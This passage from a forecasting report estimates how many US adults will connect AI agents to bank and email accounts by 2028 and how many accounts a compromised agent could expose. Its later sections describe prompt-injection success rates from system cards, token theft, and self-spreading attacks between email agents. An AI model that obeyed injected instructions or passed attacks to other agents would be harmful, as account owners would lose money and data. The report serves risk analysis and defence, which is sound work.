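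The range for staying connected is wide because half of Australia's data-sharing arrangements ended within a year, while very few LastPass customers closed their accounts after the breach. The table gives the low, middle and high assumptions for each link.

| Link in the chain | Bank account | Main email account |
|---|---|---|
| Use an assistant | 55%, 65%, 80% | 55%, 65%, 80% |
| Have seen an offer | 30%, 50%, 75% | 45%, 70%, 90% |
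| Connect | 7%, 15%, 28% | 8%, 18%, 35% |
| Still connected | 45%, 65%, 85% | 50%, 70%, 90% |
| All four multiplied | 0.5%, 3.2%, 14.3% | 1.0%, 5.7%, 22.7% |

Each row covers only the people who remain after the row above. Using the FCA's figure for all adults (13%) in the third row would double-count the reluctance of people who don't use AI, because the top row has already removed them.

The products of the four lows and the four highs are too extreme to serve as a range, because all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If each link's range has an 80% chance of containing the truth and the links are independent, their errors combine like this for the bank's upper end:

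1. Divide each high value by its middle value, which gives 1.23, 1.50, 1.87 and 1.31.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio, square it, and add the squares. The total is 0.67.
3. Take the square root, 0.82, and raise e to that power, which gives 2.27.
4. Multiply the middle estimate by the result. 3.2% × 2.27 is about 7.2%.

The same procedure gives a lower end of 1.2% for the bank and a range of 2.1% to 12.5% for email. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because a better product would persuade more people both to connect and to stay.

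If half of the people with a connected bank also have a connected inbox, the share with either is 5.7% + 1.6% = 7.3%.

### A ceiling and a speed

Frank Bass, a marketing professor, published the best-known model of how new products spread in 1969. It gives the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, in years after launch:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The parameter p is the rate at which people adopt without social influence, for example because of an advertisement or their own curiosity. The parameter q measures the influence of existing adopters, such as a colleague's recommendation. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the rest adopt at a yearly rate of p + qF. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, that rate is 3% at launch and 22% once half have adopted. Growth therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as few people remain.

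Those two values are the averages from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles.

After three years, (p + q)t is 0.41 × 3 = 1.23, and e^(−1.23) is 0.292. The numerator is 0.708 and the denominator is 1 + 12.67 × 0.292 = 4.70, so F is 0.15. Multiplying F by the ceiling gives the share of adults who have ever connected. The table uses ceilings of 35% and 5%, the ends of the range from the survey correction.

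| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters | With a 35% ceiling | With a 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 11.6% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 65% | 22.8% | 3.3% |

The forecast depends heavily on the launch date this early in the curve. For bank accounts, we could count from May 2026, when OpenAI opened its finance page. The end of 2028 is 2.6 years later, when the curve gives 4.3% with the higher ceiling and 0.6% with the lower. For email, ChatGPT Agent's launch in July 2025 is a defensible start. The end of 2028 is then 3.5 years in, and the curve gives 6.6% with the higher ceiling and 0.9% with the lower.

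These figures include people who have since disconnected. If 65% of bank users and 70% of email users stay connected, the higher ceiling implies 2.8% for banks and 4.6% for email, close to the chain's estimates of 3.2% and 5.7%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 35% ceiling and the chain's third link both come from the FCA's survey.

The value of q also needs careful interpretation, because growth can speed up without social influence. *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* tests whether differences in income can produce the same S-shaped curve, as they would if richer households bought first and others followed when they could afford to. Growth in connections to OpenAI's finance page could likewise speed up through 2026 because OpenAI is opening the page in stages, even if nobody recommends it to a friend.

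### Why early data say little about the ceiling

Soon after launch, F(t) is roughly p × t, so the share of adults who have adopted is roughly ceiling × p × t. We can estimate the product of the ceiling and p from these early data, but many combinations of the two values give the same product. The table compares two such combinations, both with q = 0.38.

| Years since launch | Ceiling 35%, p = 0.03 | Ceiling 10.5%, p = 0.10 |
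|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 22.8% | 9.5% |

A poll of 2,000 people couldn't reliably tell these apart in year two, yet by year eight one is more than twice the other.

Fitting the curve to early data still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but it is usually too low. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted so far. Across 12 innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5% in the estimated ceiling. In their simulations, the standard fitting method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. In tests on six innovations, estimates from more flexible models changed more as data accumulated.

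*The Bass Model*, a teaching note, says that regression needs at least four observations and suggests using similar products or surveys of purchase intentions when sales data are missing. Nobody outside the companies has one observation of account access in a consistent series, so forecasters can only borrow values of p and q for now. Sultan and colleagues describe a way to combine borrowed averages with new data as it arrives, so that the averages count for less each year.

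Forecasting adoption for the end of 2028 is much easier than for 2034 because the 2028 figure depends mostly on the early slope of the adoption curve.

### Weighing past products against this year's growth

The adoption histories provide a check on both methods. We guess, based on the FCA's 2% in April, that 2% to 3% of US adults will have a bank or inbox connected at the end of 2026. We then need to estimate how much that share will grow over the following two years.

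UK financial data connections grew by just under two per 100 adults a year, which would add about four points over two years. Password manager use in Pew's surveys grew by three points a year, which would add six.

Estimating the change in the delegation rate from current usage growth takes more steps. The share of ChatGPT's weekly users who use OpenAI's two work agents rose from about 1% to 3% in ten weeks, or about ten points a year if growth is steady. In Epoch AI's November 2025 poll, about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. If that figure holds for all adults, two years of steady growth would add 20 points of ChatGPT's weekly users, or seven points of all adults. If half of those new users gave an agent access to their bank account or main inbox, the delegation rate would rise by 3.5 points.

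Financial data deserves the most weight, perhaps 40%, because it involves continuing access by outside software. Password managers and current usage could have 30% each. The weighted increase is 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 4.45 percentage points, for a total of about 6.5% to 7.5%. Equal weights would give 4.5 points, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

The assumption of steady growth matters far more. If agent use kept tripling every ten weeks, every ChatGPT user would be using agents within eight months, so growth has to slow. But the current pace could last long enough to make a straight-line forecast much too low. Forecasters should give usage data more weight once a company has published several counts of the same product, all measured the same way, and more still if the counts are of connected accounts.

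### A default from a phone maker

The curve assumes that each adopter makes a decision and that the ceiling stays fixed. Turning access on by default would violate both assumptions. Suppose half of US adults use phones from one maker, which adds a setup screen with an agent's access to email already selected. If 40% of those users press "Continue", the delegation rate would rise by up to 20 points within months. By comparison, the curve with a 35% ceiling is rising by only about three points a year at 3.5 years after launch.

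An extended version of the model wouldn't fix this. It multiplies the rate of adoption by a measure of marketing effort, which *The Bass Model* sets at 2 when advertising is double its usual level. More marketing brings adoption forward without changing the ceiling, whereas a preselected setting also reaches people who would never have looked for an agent.

AI built into familiar products already reaches many people. In Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026), 21% of US adults had used Gemini in the past week, and 32% of those had used it inside another Google product, such as Gmail or Docs. That is about 7% of all adults. Many were probably summarising or drafting text, which wouldn't count as giving an agent access to an account, but if Google turned those features into an agent, it wouldn't have to find new users.

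It is better to model a default as a separate event than as faster growth. A 10% chance of a default that adds 20 percentage points by the end of 2028 raises the average forecast from 7.3% to 9.3%. The median forecast hardly changes, because there is a 90% chance that no such default happens. The possibility mostly raises the top of the range.

### What other forecasters have published

None of the public forecasts below is about account access. The best come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 339 experts who make regular forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the forecast was made, and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. The panel's newer questions, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters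 Update Their AI Timelines*, are about AI's capabilities and its overall effect on society.

*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a market on the same work-hours question at Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, put the middle outcome between 20% and 25%, a little above the experts. Another Manifold market, *Will over 50% of households in any developed country*, gave a 55% chance that more than half of households in at least one developed country will use an AI assistant for daily decisions by the end of 2030. A family that asks a chatbot to plan its meals would count. Only one country needs to qualify, so the forecast is only weak evidence about the US.

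Analysts mostly forecast what businesses will do. The research firm Gartner predicted that AI agents will handle more than $15 trillion of purchases between businesses by 2028 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also expects that by 2028 most enterprises will abandon AI that merely assists in favour of systems with authority to act (Gartner, 2026). Employers would grant that authority, so neither forecast helps much with personal accounts.

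| Forecaster | What the forecast measures | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | US work hours assisted by AI | 2030 | 18% |
| Expert panel | Adults with daily AI companionship | 2030 | 15% |
| Manifold | US work hours assisted by AI | 2030 | 20–25% |
| Manifold | Chance that over half of households in some developed country use AI for daily decisions | End of 2030 | 55% |
| Gartner | Business purchases that go through agents | 2028 | Over $15 trillion |

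Earlier forecasts about consumer agents have tended to be too optimistic. Manifold's *Web agents will go mainstream* reproduces a prediction that this would happen in 2025 and that consumers would be the biggest near-term market. ChatGPT Agent peaked that year at 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, predicted in 2025 that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout, in which an agent completes the purchase. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this a miss. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* explains how someone could have mistaken it for a hit. Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025 to AI and agent influence, but that includes purchases people made themselves after taking a chatbot's advice. EMARKETER expected AI platforms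 to account for 1.5% of US online retail sales in 2026.

Both of the forecasts that missed predicted that people would let agents act sooner than they did. Two forecasts are a small sample, but this is a reason to be cautious in forecasting the higher permission levels.

Few forecasters publish their track record. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because it didn't attach probabilities, and being right half the time is only impressive if the predictions seemed unlikely when they were made. Some of Gartner's predictions are hard to grade. Gartner (2024) predicted that 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structures through 2026, and checking that would require data on why thousands of employers cut management jobs.

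### Ranges for the end of 2028

The forecasts in the next table are this report's own estimates, starting from the chain's middle values. The ranges should contain the outcome eight times in ten, and they allow for a default and for errors in the method. Each person counts once per column, at the highest permission level that applies. The decimals are there so that the columns add up.

| Permission level | Bank account | Main email account | Either |
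|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 2.9% (1–8%) | 1.4% (0.3–6%) | 2.9% (1–8%) |
| Acts with approval each time | 0.2% (0–1.5%) | 2.9% (0.8–14%) | 3.0% (0.9–14%) |
| Acts alone within limits | 0.1% (0–1%) | 1.4% (0.2–6%) | 1.4% (0.2–6%) |
| Any level | 3.2% (1–9%) | 5.7% (2–18%) | 7.3% (2.5–20%) |

Nearly all access in the bank column is read-only because the banks restrict it. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let authorised connections read balances but don't let outside agents move money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributed the restrictions to security concerns. Survey answers about agents that move money are therefore almost irrelevant to the 2028 figure for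 outside agents.

The banks could still supply the agents themselves. JPMorgan is building a service called Smart Cash that sweeps money between accounts, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A sweep might count as an AI agent if it decides how much to move, but not if it follows fixed rules.

For email, the table assumes that half of connected inboxes have an agent that asks before acting, a quarter have one that acts alone and a quarter have one that can only read. This split is the weakest part of the forecast. The OpenClaw students' reactions suggest that people will want an agent to ask first, but the habits of experienced Claude Code users suggest that they will let it act alone. A single change to a product's default settings could also move most people from one level to the other within a week.

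Some observations would justify changing these figures before 2028:

- *A count of people with a bank connected.* With a 35% ceiling, the curve has about 1.4% of US adults, or 3.8 million people, connecting a bank by the end of June 2027. With a 5% ceiling it is about half a million. A count above 8 million from Plaid would justify doubling the bank forecast, and one below a million would justify at least halving it.
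- *A setup screen from Apple or Google.* If one of them offers an agent access to email by default, the middle forecast for email should move to between 20% and 30%.
- *Permission to move money.* Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. If the rules let outside agents make payments with the customer's approval, 1% would be a better middle estimate for that level.
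- *Retention.* If only half of bank users are still connected, instead of 65%, the bank forecast falls from 3.2% to 2.4%.
- *A widely reported theft.* The LastPass case suggests subtracting a year's growth, about two points from the total, and more if an email provider cancels an agent's tokens.

A firm promise to cover agents' mistakes would matter too. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule assigning liability for purchases made by agents. Such a rule would increase access to stored cards more than access to the accounts in the table, so it should change these figures only slightly.

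Better data on the share of people who accept an offer would improve the forecast most. Raising that share from 7% to 28% increases the bank forecast from 1.5% to 5.9%, while raising assistant use from 55% to 80% increases it only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

### Scoring the forecast

A poll is the most practical way to resolve the question, and a suitable one already exists. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly survey, begun in October, of about 2,000 US adults recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. The survey covers AI use, so someone would need to add questions about connected accounts, preferably in 2027 to establish a trend.

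A survey question about account access shouldn't mention agents. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 29% of Americans named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind, while fewer than 1% named AI agents. "Can any AI app or assistant search your main email account?" is easier to answer, and the pollster could then ask whether it can send messages and whether it asks first. Many people won't know, so the pollster could ask some respondents to open their settings and report what they see, though company records would be better still.

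The wording of the questions also has to stay the same. Epoch AI changed several questions between July and October 2026, for instance from "past week" to "past 7 days", and warned that this may affect comparisons. Pew Research Center (2026) added a note to its chart of chatbot use because its 2024 question was different.

Even a perfect question leaves sampling error. With an effective sample of 2,000, a result of 7% has a 90% confidence interval of about 6.1% to 8.0%, and a result of 1.4% has an interval of 1.0% to 1.9%. The poll is therefore precise enough to score forecasts of the total fairly well, but it would be hard to tell which of two forecasts, 1.2% or 1.6%, was more accurate for agents that act alone. Combining several monthly polls would narrow these intervals.

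The interval score is a suitable measure for a range, and lower scores are better. It equals the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. The table compares the range above for either account with a more confident rival's range of 5% to 9%.

| Outcome | Score for 2.5–20% | Score for 5–9% |
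|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.5 | 4 + 10 × 2 = 24 |
| 7% | 17.5 | 4 |
| 22% | 17.5 + 10 × 2 = 37.5 | 4 + 10 × 13 = 134 |

The rival scores much better if the outcome is near the middle and much worse if a default is introduced. A forecaster therefore can't improve their expected score by giving a range much wider or narrower than the one they believe.

The Brier score suits yes-or-no versions of the forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The ranges above imply roughly a 35% chance that more than 10% of adults will have either account connected. If that doesn't happen, the score is 0.35² = 0.12, and if it does, the score is 0.65² = 0.42. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecast has to score lower than that.

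One resolved forecast can't show whether a forecaster is good, and the 12 figures in the table of ranges are too closely related to count as 12 tests. Forecasters can learn more if they record their estimate for each link in the chain in advance. Suppose the poll finds that 3% of adults have connected a bank, very close to the forecast, but also that 90% of assistant users had seen an offer and only 8% of those accepted. The forecast would have scored well because two errors cancelled out, and the forecaster would know to lower the acceptance rate next time.

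## From delegation rates to accounts exposed when agents are compromised

The forecast of 7.3% for the end of 2028 is a share of people, but an outsider who steers an agent or steals its tokens gets into accounts. A forecaster therefore has to convert the delegation rate into exposure, which is the number of accounts an agent failure could reach, before counting how many would be harmed:

exposure = population × delegation rate × connected accounts per delegator

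A delegator is anyone counted in the delegation rate. If a population has 250 million adults, slightly fewer than the US, with a delegation rate of 10% and three accounts per delegator, exposure is 250 million × 0.10 × 3 = 75 million accounts. Dana has three accounts exposed if her bank login opens a checking and a savings account and she also connects Gmail.

The 10% is a round number within the forecast's range of 2.5% to 20%. At three accounts per person, that range corresponds to about 19 million to 150 million accounts.

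The number of accounts per delegator has to be the mean, which can be well above the number most delegators have. If nine delegators in ten connect two accounts and the tenth lets an agent use a browser signed in to 30 sites, the mean is 4.8. Few people could list all 30 sites in a survey, so estimating the mean probably requires company records. The formula counts only the accounts an agent can open directly and leaves out those whose passwords an attacker could reset through a connected inbox.

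It helps to calculate exposure separately for each permission level. The forecast is that 1.4% of 250 million adults, or 3.5 million people, will have a main email account in which an agent can act on its own. If the concern is agents sending fraudulent email, 3.5 million is a better starting figure than 75 million.

### Separate attacks and a shared failure

Suppose that attackers compromise 0.5% of the exposed accounts each year, and that each compromise is independent of the others. That comes to 375,000 accounts a year, or about 1,000 a day, and chance would change the yearly total by only about 1,200 either way. A support desk or an insurer can plan for a number that steady once it has a good estimate of the annual compromise rate.

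Now suppose one provider holds half of the connections, and a system all its customers depend on fails, such as the store where it keeps their access tokens. The failure exposes 37.5 million accounts. If outsiders misuse a fifth of them before the provider shuts off access, that is 7.5 million accounts at once, as many as the separate attacks would reach in 20 years. With a 2% chance of such a failure each year, the expected number of misused accounts is 7.5 million × 0.02 = 150,000 a year.

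| | Separate attacks | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accounts a year | 375,000 | 150,000 |
| Accounts in a typical year | 375,000 | 0 |
| Accounts in the worst year out of 50 | About 376,000 | 7.5 million |

The shared failure happens in one year in 50 on average and leads to the misuse of 7.5 million accounts. That averages 150,000 accounts a year, which makes it the smaller problem by expected numbers. But a bank that hired enough staff for the average would have nothing for them to do in most years and far too few of them when a failure happened. The chance of at least one such failure over ten years is 18%.

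A wrong estimate also takes a long time to correct from experience. The probability of five years without a compromise is 90% if the true chance is 2% a year, and 77% if it is 5%. An agent provider's clean record since 2025 therefore barely helps in choosing between the two estimates.

Market share determines how large a shared failure can be. The next table divides the same 75 million accounts among providers of equal size. Each provider has a 2% chance of failing each year, independently of the others, and loses a fifth of its connections when it fails.

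| Number of providers | Accounts misused in one failure | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Expected accounts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 million | 2% | 300,000 |
| 2 | 7.5 million | 4% | 300,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 million | 18% | 300,000 |

Concentrating accounts among fewer providers doesn't change the average number exposed, but it makes failures rarer and larger. In practice the 2% would differ between providers. It's hard to say whether it would be higher or lower for large companies, because they can afford better security but are also more tempting targets.

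Treating each well-known company as a separate provider may also be wrong. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all reach US bank accounts through Plaid, so for some kinds of failure they count as one provider with a very large share. Several products may likewise run on the same AI model and share its weaknesses.

A phone maker that switched on email access by default would raise both the delegation rate and the concentration of accounts in one company's agent. Adding 20 percentage points to the rate would connect 50 million more inboxes to that agent. Misuse of a fifth of those would affect 10 million inboxes, not counting any accounts that people had connected by choice.

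### The theft of the Drift tokens

The closest real case to this kind of failure involved Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft that businesses use to deal with potential customers. Many of these businesses had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm MWE, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens used for these connections.

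Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, found that the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The thieves also got into a small number of mailboxes on Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for businesses, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft responded by revoking the tokens.

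One theft at one supplier exposed data at hundreds of organisations, and none of the reports suggests that anyone had to fool the chat agent. Tests of how well an AI model resists manipulation therefore don't cover this risk. If the thieves had the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later, when the first known misuse took place.

We can't get the numbers in the worked example from the Drift case, though. To check the assumption that outsiders misuse a fifth of connections, we would need to know how many organisations had connected Drift in total. The 700 organisations are also businesses, each with many customers' records, so we can't treat 700 as a count of personal accounts.

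The 2% yearly chance is just as hard to check. If Drift were the only such theft among 50 comparable companies over one year, the best estimate would be 2%, but the 90% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 9.5%. The LastPass breach is another shared failure, although those thieves got encrypted vaults rather than working tokens. Adding it would improve the estimate only if someone also counted the similar companies that had no such theft.

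### How often prompt injection works

Prompt injection is the other main way to compromise an agent. AI companies now measure how well their models resist it and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's resistance to instructions hidden in outside content was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

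In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results with and without its safeguards against prompt injection. These safeguards check what the model reads and, in the browser, what it is about to do. The table adds an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026).

| Model and task | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
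|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, using a browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Fable 5, using a browser | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, using a browser | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The two Fable models were tested on different browser scenarios from Opus 4.8, so the fall from 31.5% to 2.64% isn't a clean measure of progress. The coding attackers practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each, conditions Anthropic describes as more generous than real attackers could expect.

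The right-hand column is the relevant one for people who use Anthropic's own products. Claude Cowork, the product in the Fable browser tests, always runs at least some of the safeguards, so its users can't choose the set-up behind the alarming figures on the left. The left-hand figures may be closer to the truth for people who use OpenClaw, because a safeguard that Anthropic adds to its own products won't necessarily protect someone else's.

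Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. Fable 5.1's browser test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. If attempts within a scenario mostly succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 3%.

The model a person picks isn't always the one that acts. When Anthropic's filters detect a risky topic, an older model takes over from Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack was on a response from the older model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Tests of the whole product are therefore more useful to a forecaster, since a test of the newest model alone could make the product seem safer than it is.

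Attack success rates differ greatly between companies' models. Gray Swan, a security firm, tests models with 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, in 9.2%, and against most of the others in 24% to 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests and did so without the special safeguards on Claude.

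These scores also go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out, attacks on it succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The Fable 5.1 system card puts the figure for the same model at 4.8%, using a newer version of the benchmark with hundreds of added attacks.

### From a test score to a yearly rate

A success rate per attempt isn't a yearly chance of being compromised, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out. To get from one to the other, a forecaster also needs the number of attempts an agent meets in a year:

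yearly chance = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts

At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, between two and three attempts per agent each year would produce the 0.5% in the worked example. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, one attempt a year for every eight agents would be enough.

No company seems to publish the number of attempts. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way, so the number will probably rise. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams breaking AI agents, including Anthropic's browser extension, within ten days in July. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how many people have suffered one, so the 0.5% remains an assumption.

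The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but test results suggest they are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Evidently, attacks succeed early in some situations and fail in others however often the attacker tries.

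A published average attack success rate of 0.21% could mean that each attack compromises about one agent in 500, or that about one attack in 500 compromises every agent. In the first case, an email sent to 25 million connected inboxes compromises roughly 50,000 of them. In the second, about one such email in 500 compromises all 25 million, and the rest compromise none.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but there are reasons to lean towards the second case. Prompt injections will remain a series of separate attacks only as long as nobody finds one that works widely. Everyone who uses a provider's agent gets the same model with the same safeguards, and Anthropic warns that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that worked on several companies' models, so the same weakness may affect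 more than one provider.

### When attacks spread from agent to agent

An agent that can send messages may pass an attack on to other agents. On average, each compromised agent compromises this many more:

new compromises per agent = contacts reached × delegation rate × success rate

Suppose that a compromised agent writes to 50 people, a fraction d of them have delegated account access to an agent, and 10% of attacks on those agents succeed. Each compromised agent then compromises an average of 50 × d × 0.10 = 5d others, which reaches 1 when the delegation rate d is 20%. If d is below 20%, each round of the attack is smaller than the last and the attack dies out. The eventual total is then the number of agents compromised at the start divided by (1 − 5d). If d is above 20%, each round is larger, and the attack grows until somebody stops it or few uncompromised agents are left.

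| Delegation rate | New compromises per agent | Total if 1,000 agents are compromised at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | About 1,300 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 18% | 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 1.5 | Keeps growing |

The number of accounts exposed rises in proportion to the delegation rate, but the damage from a spreading attack rises slowly at first and then very fast. A forecaster who uses only a middle estimate of the delegation rate will miss the fast rise. It's better to estimate how likely the rate is to pass the threshold where that rise begins.

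The relevant rate is the share of people whose agent reads incoming messages and can send without asking, since an agent that can only read cannot pass the attack on by email. The forecast is that 1.4% of adults will give an agent this access, with a range of 0.2% to 6%. Even at 6%, each compromised agent would compromise only 0.3 others on average, on these assumptions. Agents that ask before sending could add to the spread, because people used to approving requests will approve some bad ones, but on the middle forecast there are too few of these agents to change the result.

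Sustained spread looks even less likely at recent success rates. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 0.21%, an attack that reached 50 contacts per agent would die out even if everyone in the country had delegated. With a delegation rate of 20%, each compromised agent would have to reach about 2,400 people for the attack to keep spreading.

A shared weakness could overturn this conclusion. Suppose an attack works on every agent from a provider with half the market and fails on all other agents. The success rate is then 50%, and with 50 contacts the threshold falls from 20% to 4%, which is within the forecast's range. Market share therefore affects how far an attack can spread as well as how many accounts a single failure can expose.

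National averages also hide clusters. If 60% of a company's staff use an agent that can send email, and each compromised agent writes to 50 colleagues, a 10% success rate gives three new compromises per agent. The attack could then spread through the company while dying out everywhere else. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported an extreme example in which researchers showed that one compromised agent on Google's platform for building agents could take over every other agent in the same project.

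In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a self-spreading attack, and showed it passing between AI email assistants in a test environment. The models they tested are long out of date, so their results show that this kind of spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed today.

The formula's simplifications mostly exaggerate the spread. Contacts overlap, so many messages would go to agents that are already compromised, and spam filters would stop others. But people whose agents act alone probably know more such people than the average person does, which makes spread easier.

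### What limits and revocation change

To see what protective measures achieve, we can extend the example of the provider with half the market:

loss = working connections × share misused before shutdown × loss per misused account

If we assume for simplicity that every account can spend money and that the average loss is $400, the total loss is 37.5 million × 0.2 × $400 = $3 billion. The table shows how changing one term at a time affects the total.

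| Measure | Accounts misused | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 million | $3 billion |
| Spending limit of $100 per account | 7.5 million | $750 million |
| Half of the connections have already expired | 3.75 million | $1.5 billion |
| Shutdown after one day instead of ten | 750,000 | $300 million |
| Read-only access throughout | 7.5 million | No payments, but outsiders can still copy data |

Because the terms are multiplied together, the reductions from measures that act on different terms also multiply. The spending limit and the one-day shutdown together cut the loss to $75 million, a fortieth of the original.

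Read-only access doesn't reduce exposure, because outsiders can still get into the account. For a bank account, it prevents the theft of money, the most expensive outcome, but outsiders can still steal information that could help them write a convincing scam. It protects an inbox much less, because a thief can read password reset links. The limit also has to apply to the access token, not just the app's settings.

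*Spending limits* cap the loss only if they cover total spending over a period. A limit of $100 per purchase allows 20 purchases of $100 in an afternoon, whereas a limit of $100 per month allows only one. Limits are most useful against shared failures, because they work even if nobody notices the problem. A bank may notice strange purchases when one customer is attacked separately, but it may not be able to rely on this when millions of accounts are compromised at once.

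*Short-lived tokens* reduce the number of stolen tokens that still work when a thief tries them. If the Drift tokens had lasted 30 days and not been renewable, any stolen by the end of June would have expired before 8 August. But a thief who also takes a refresh token can get a new access token when the old one expires, so exposure depends on the lifetime of the longest-lived credential the thief can use. Expiry also reduces exposure by ending some connections that their owners would have kept.

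*Fast revocation* reduces the share of accounts misused. The one-day row assumes that outsiders work through the accounts at a steady pace, reaching 20% in ten days and therefore 2% in one day. If they expected a quick response, they would work faster, and revocation would prevent less misuse. Revocation also can't begin until someone notices the compromise, and it doesn't recover anything already copied.

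Cutting off agents' access quickly matters most when an attack spreads from one agent to another. Suppose that 1,000 agents are compromised at the start, and that each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.5 others in the next hour and none after that. The total reaches about 32,000 agents after six hours and about 387,000 after 12. An email provider that can cut off every agent in an afternoon can therefore limit the damage far more than any individual user can by checking a settings page.

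### Would banks absorb most of the losses?

One objection is that banks already deal with stolen cards and passwords on a huge scale. They block suspicious payments and refund many of the ones they miss, so even a large agent failure might cost customers little.

For payments, the objection is largely right, because nearly all connected bank accounts are forecast to be read-only in 2028. A bank may also spot a shared failure more easily than separate thefts, because thousands of odd requests would arrive through the same app. The bank could then block that app. If banks prevented or refunded 90% of the losses in the example, customers would bear $300 million of the $3 billion.

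However, refunds only move the cost to somebody else, and they could be slow. If each of the 7.5 million cases took half an hour of staff time, clearing them would take about 1,900 people a full year. Banks might also dispute refunds, because the law on payments by a compromised agent is unsettled.

The objection is weak outside banking. Personal inboxes have no fraud department, and nobody can undo the leak of a medical letter or an insulting message sent to every client. In the forecast, far more agents can act in an inbox than in a bank account, so much of the harm from compromised agents could occur where banks have no role. Fraud controls are therefore a reason to lower the estimate of money lost through payments, but not the estimate of how many accounts are exposed.

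## Exposure when the agent itself misbehaves

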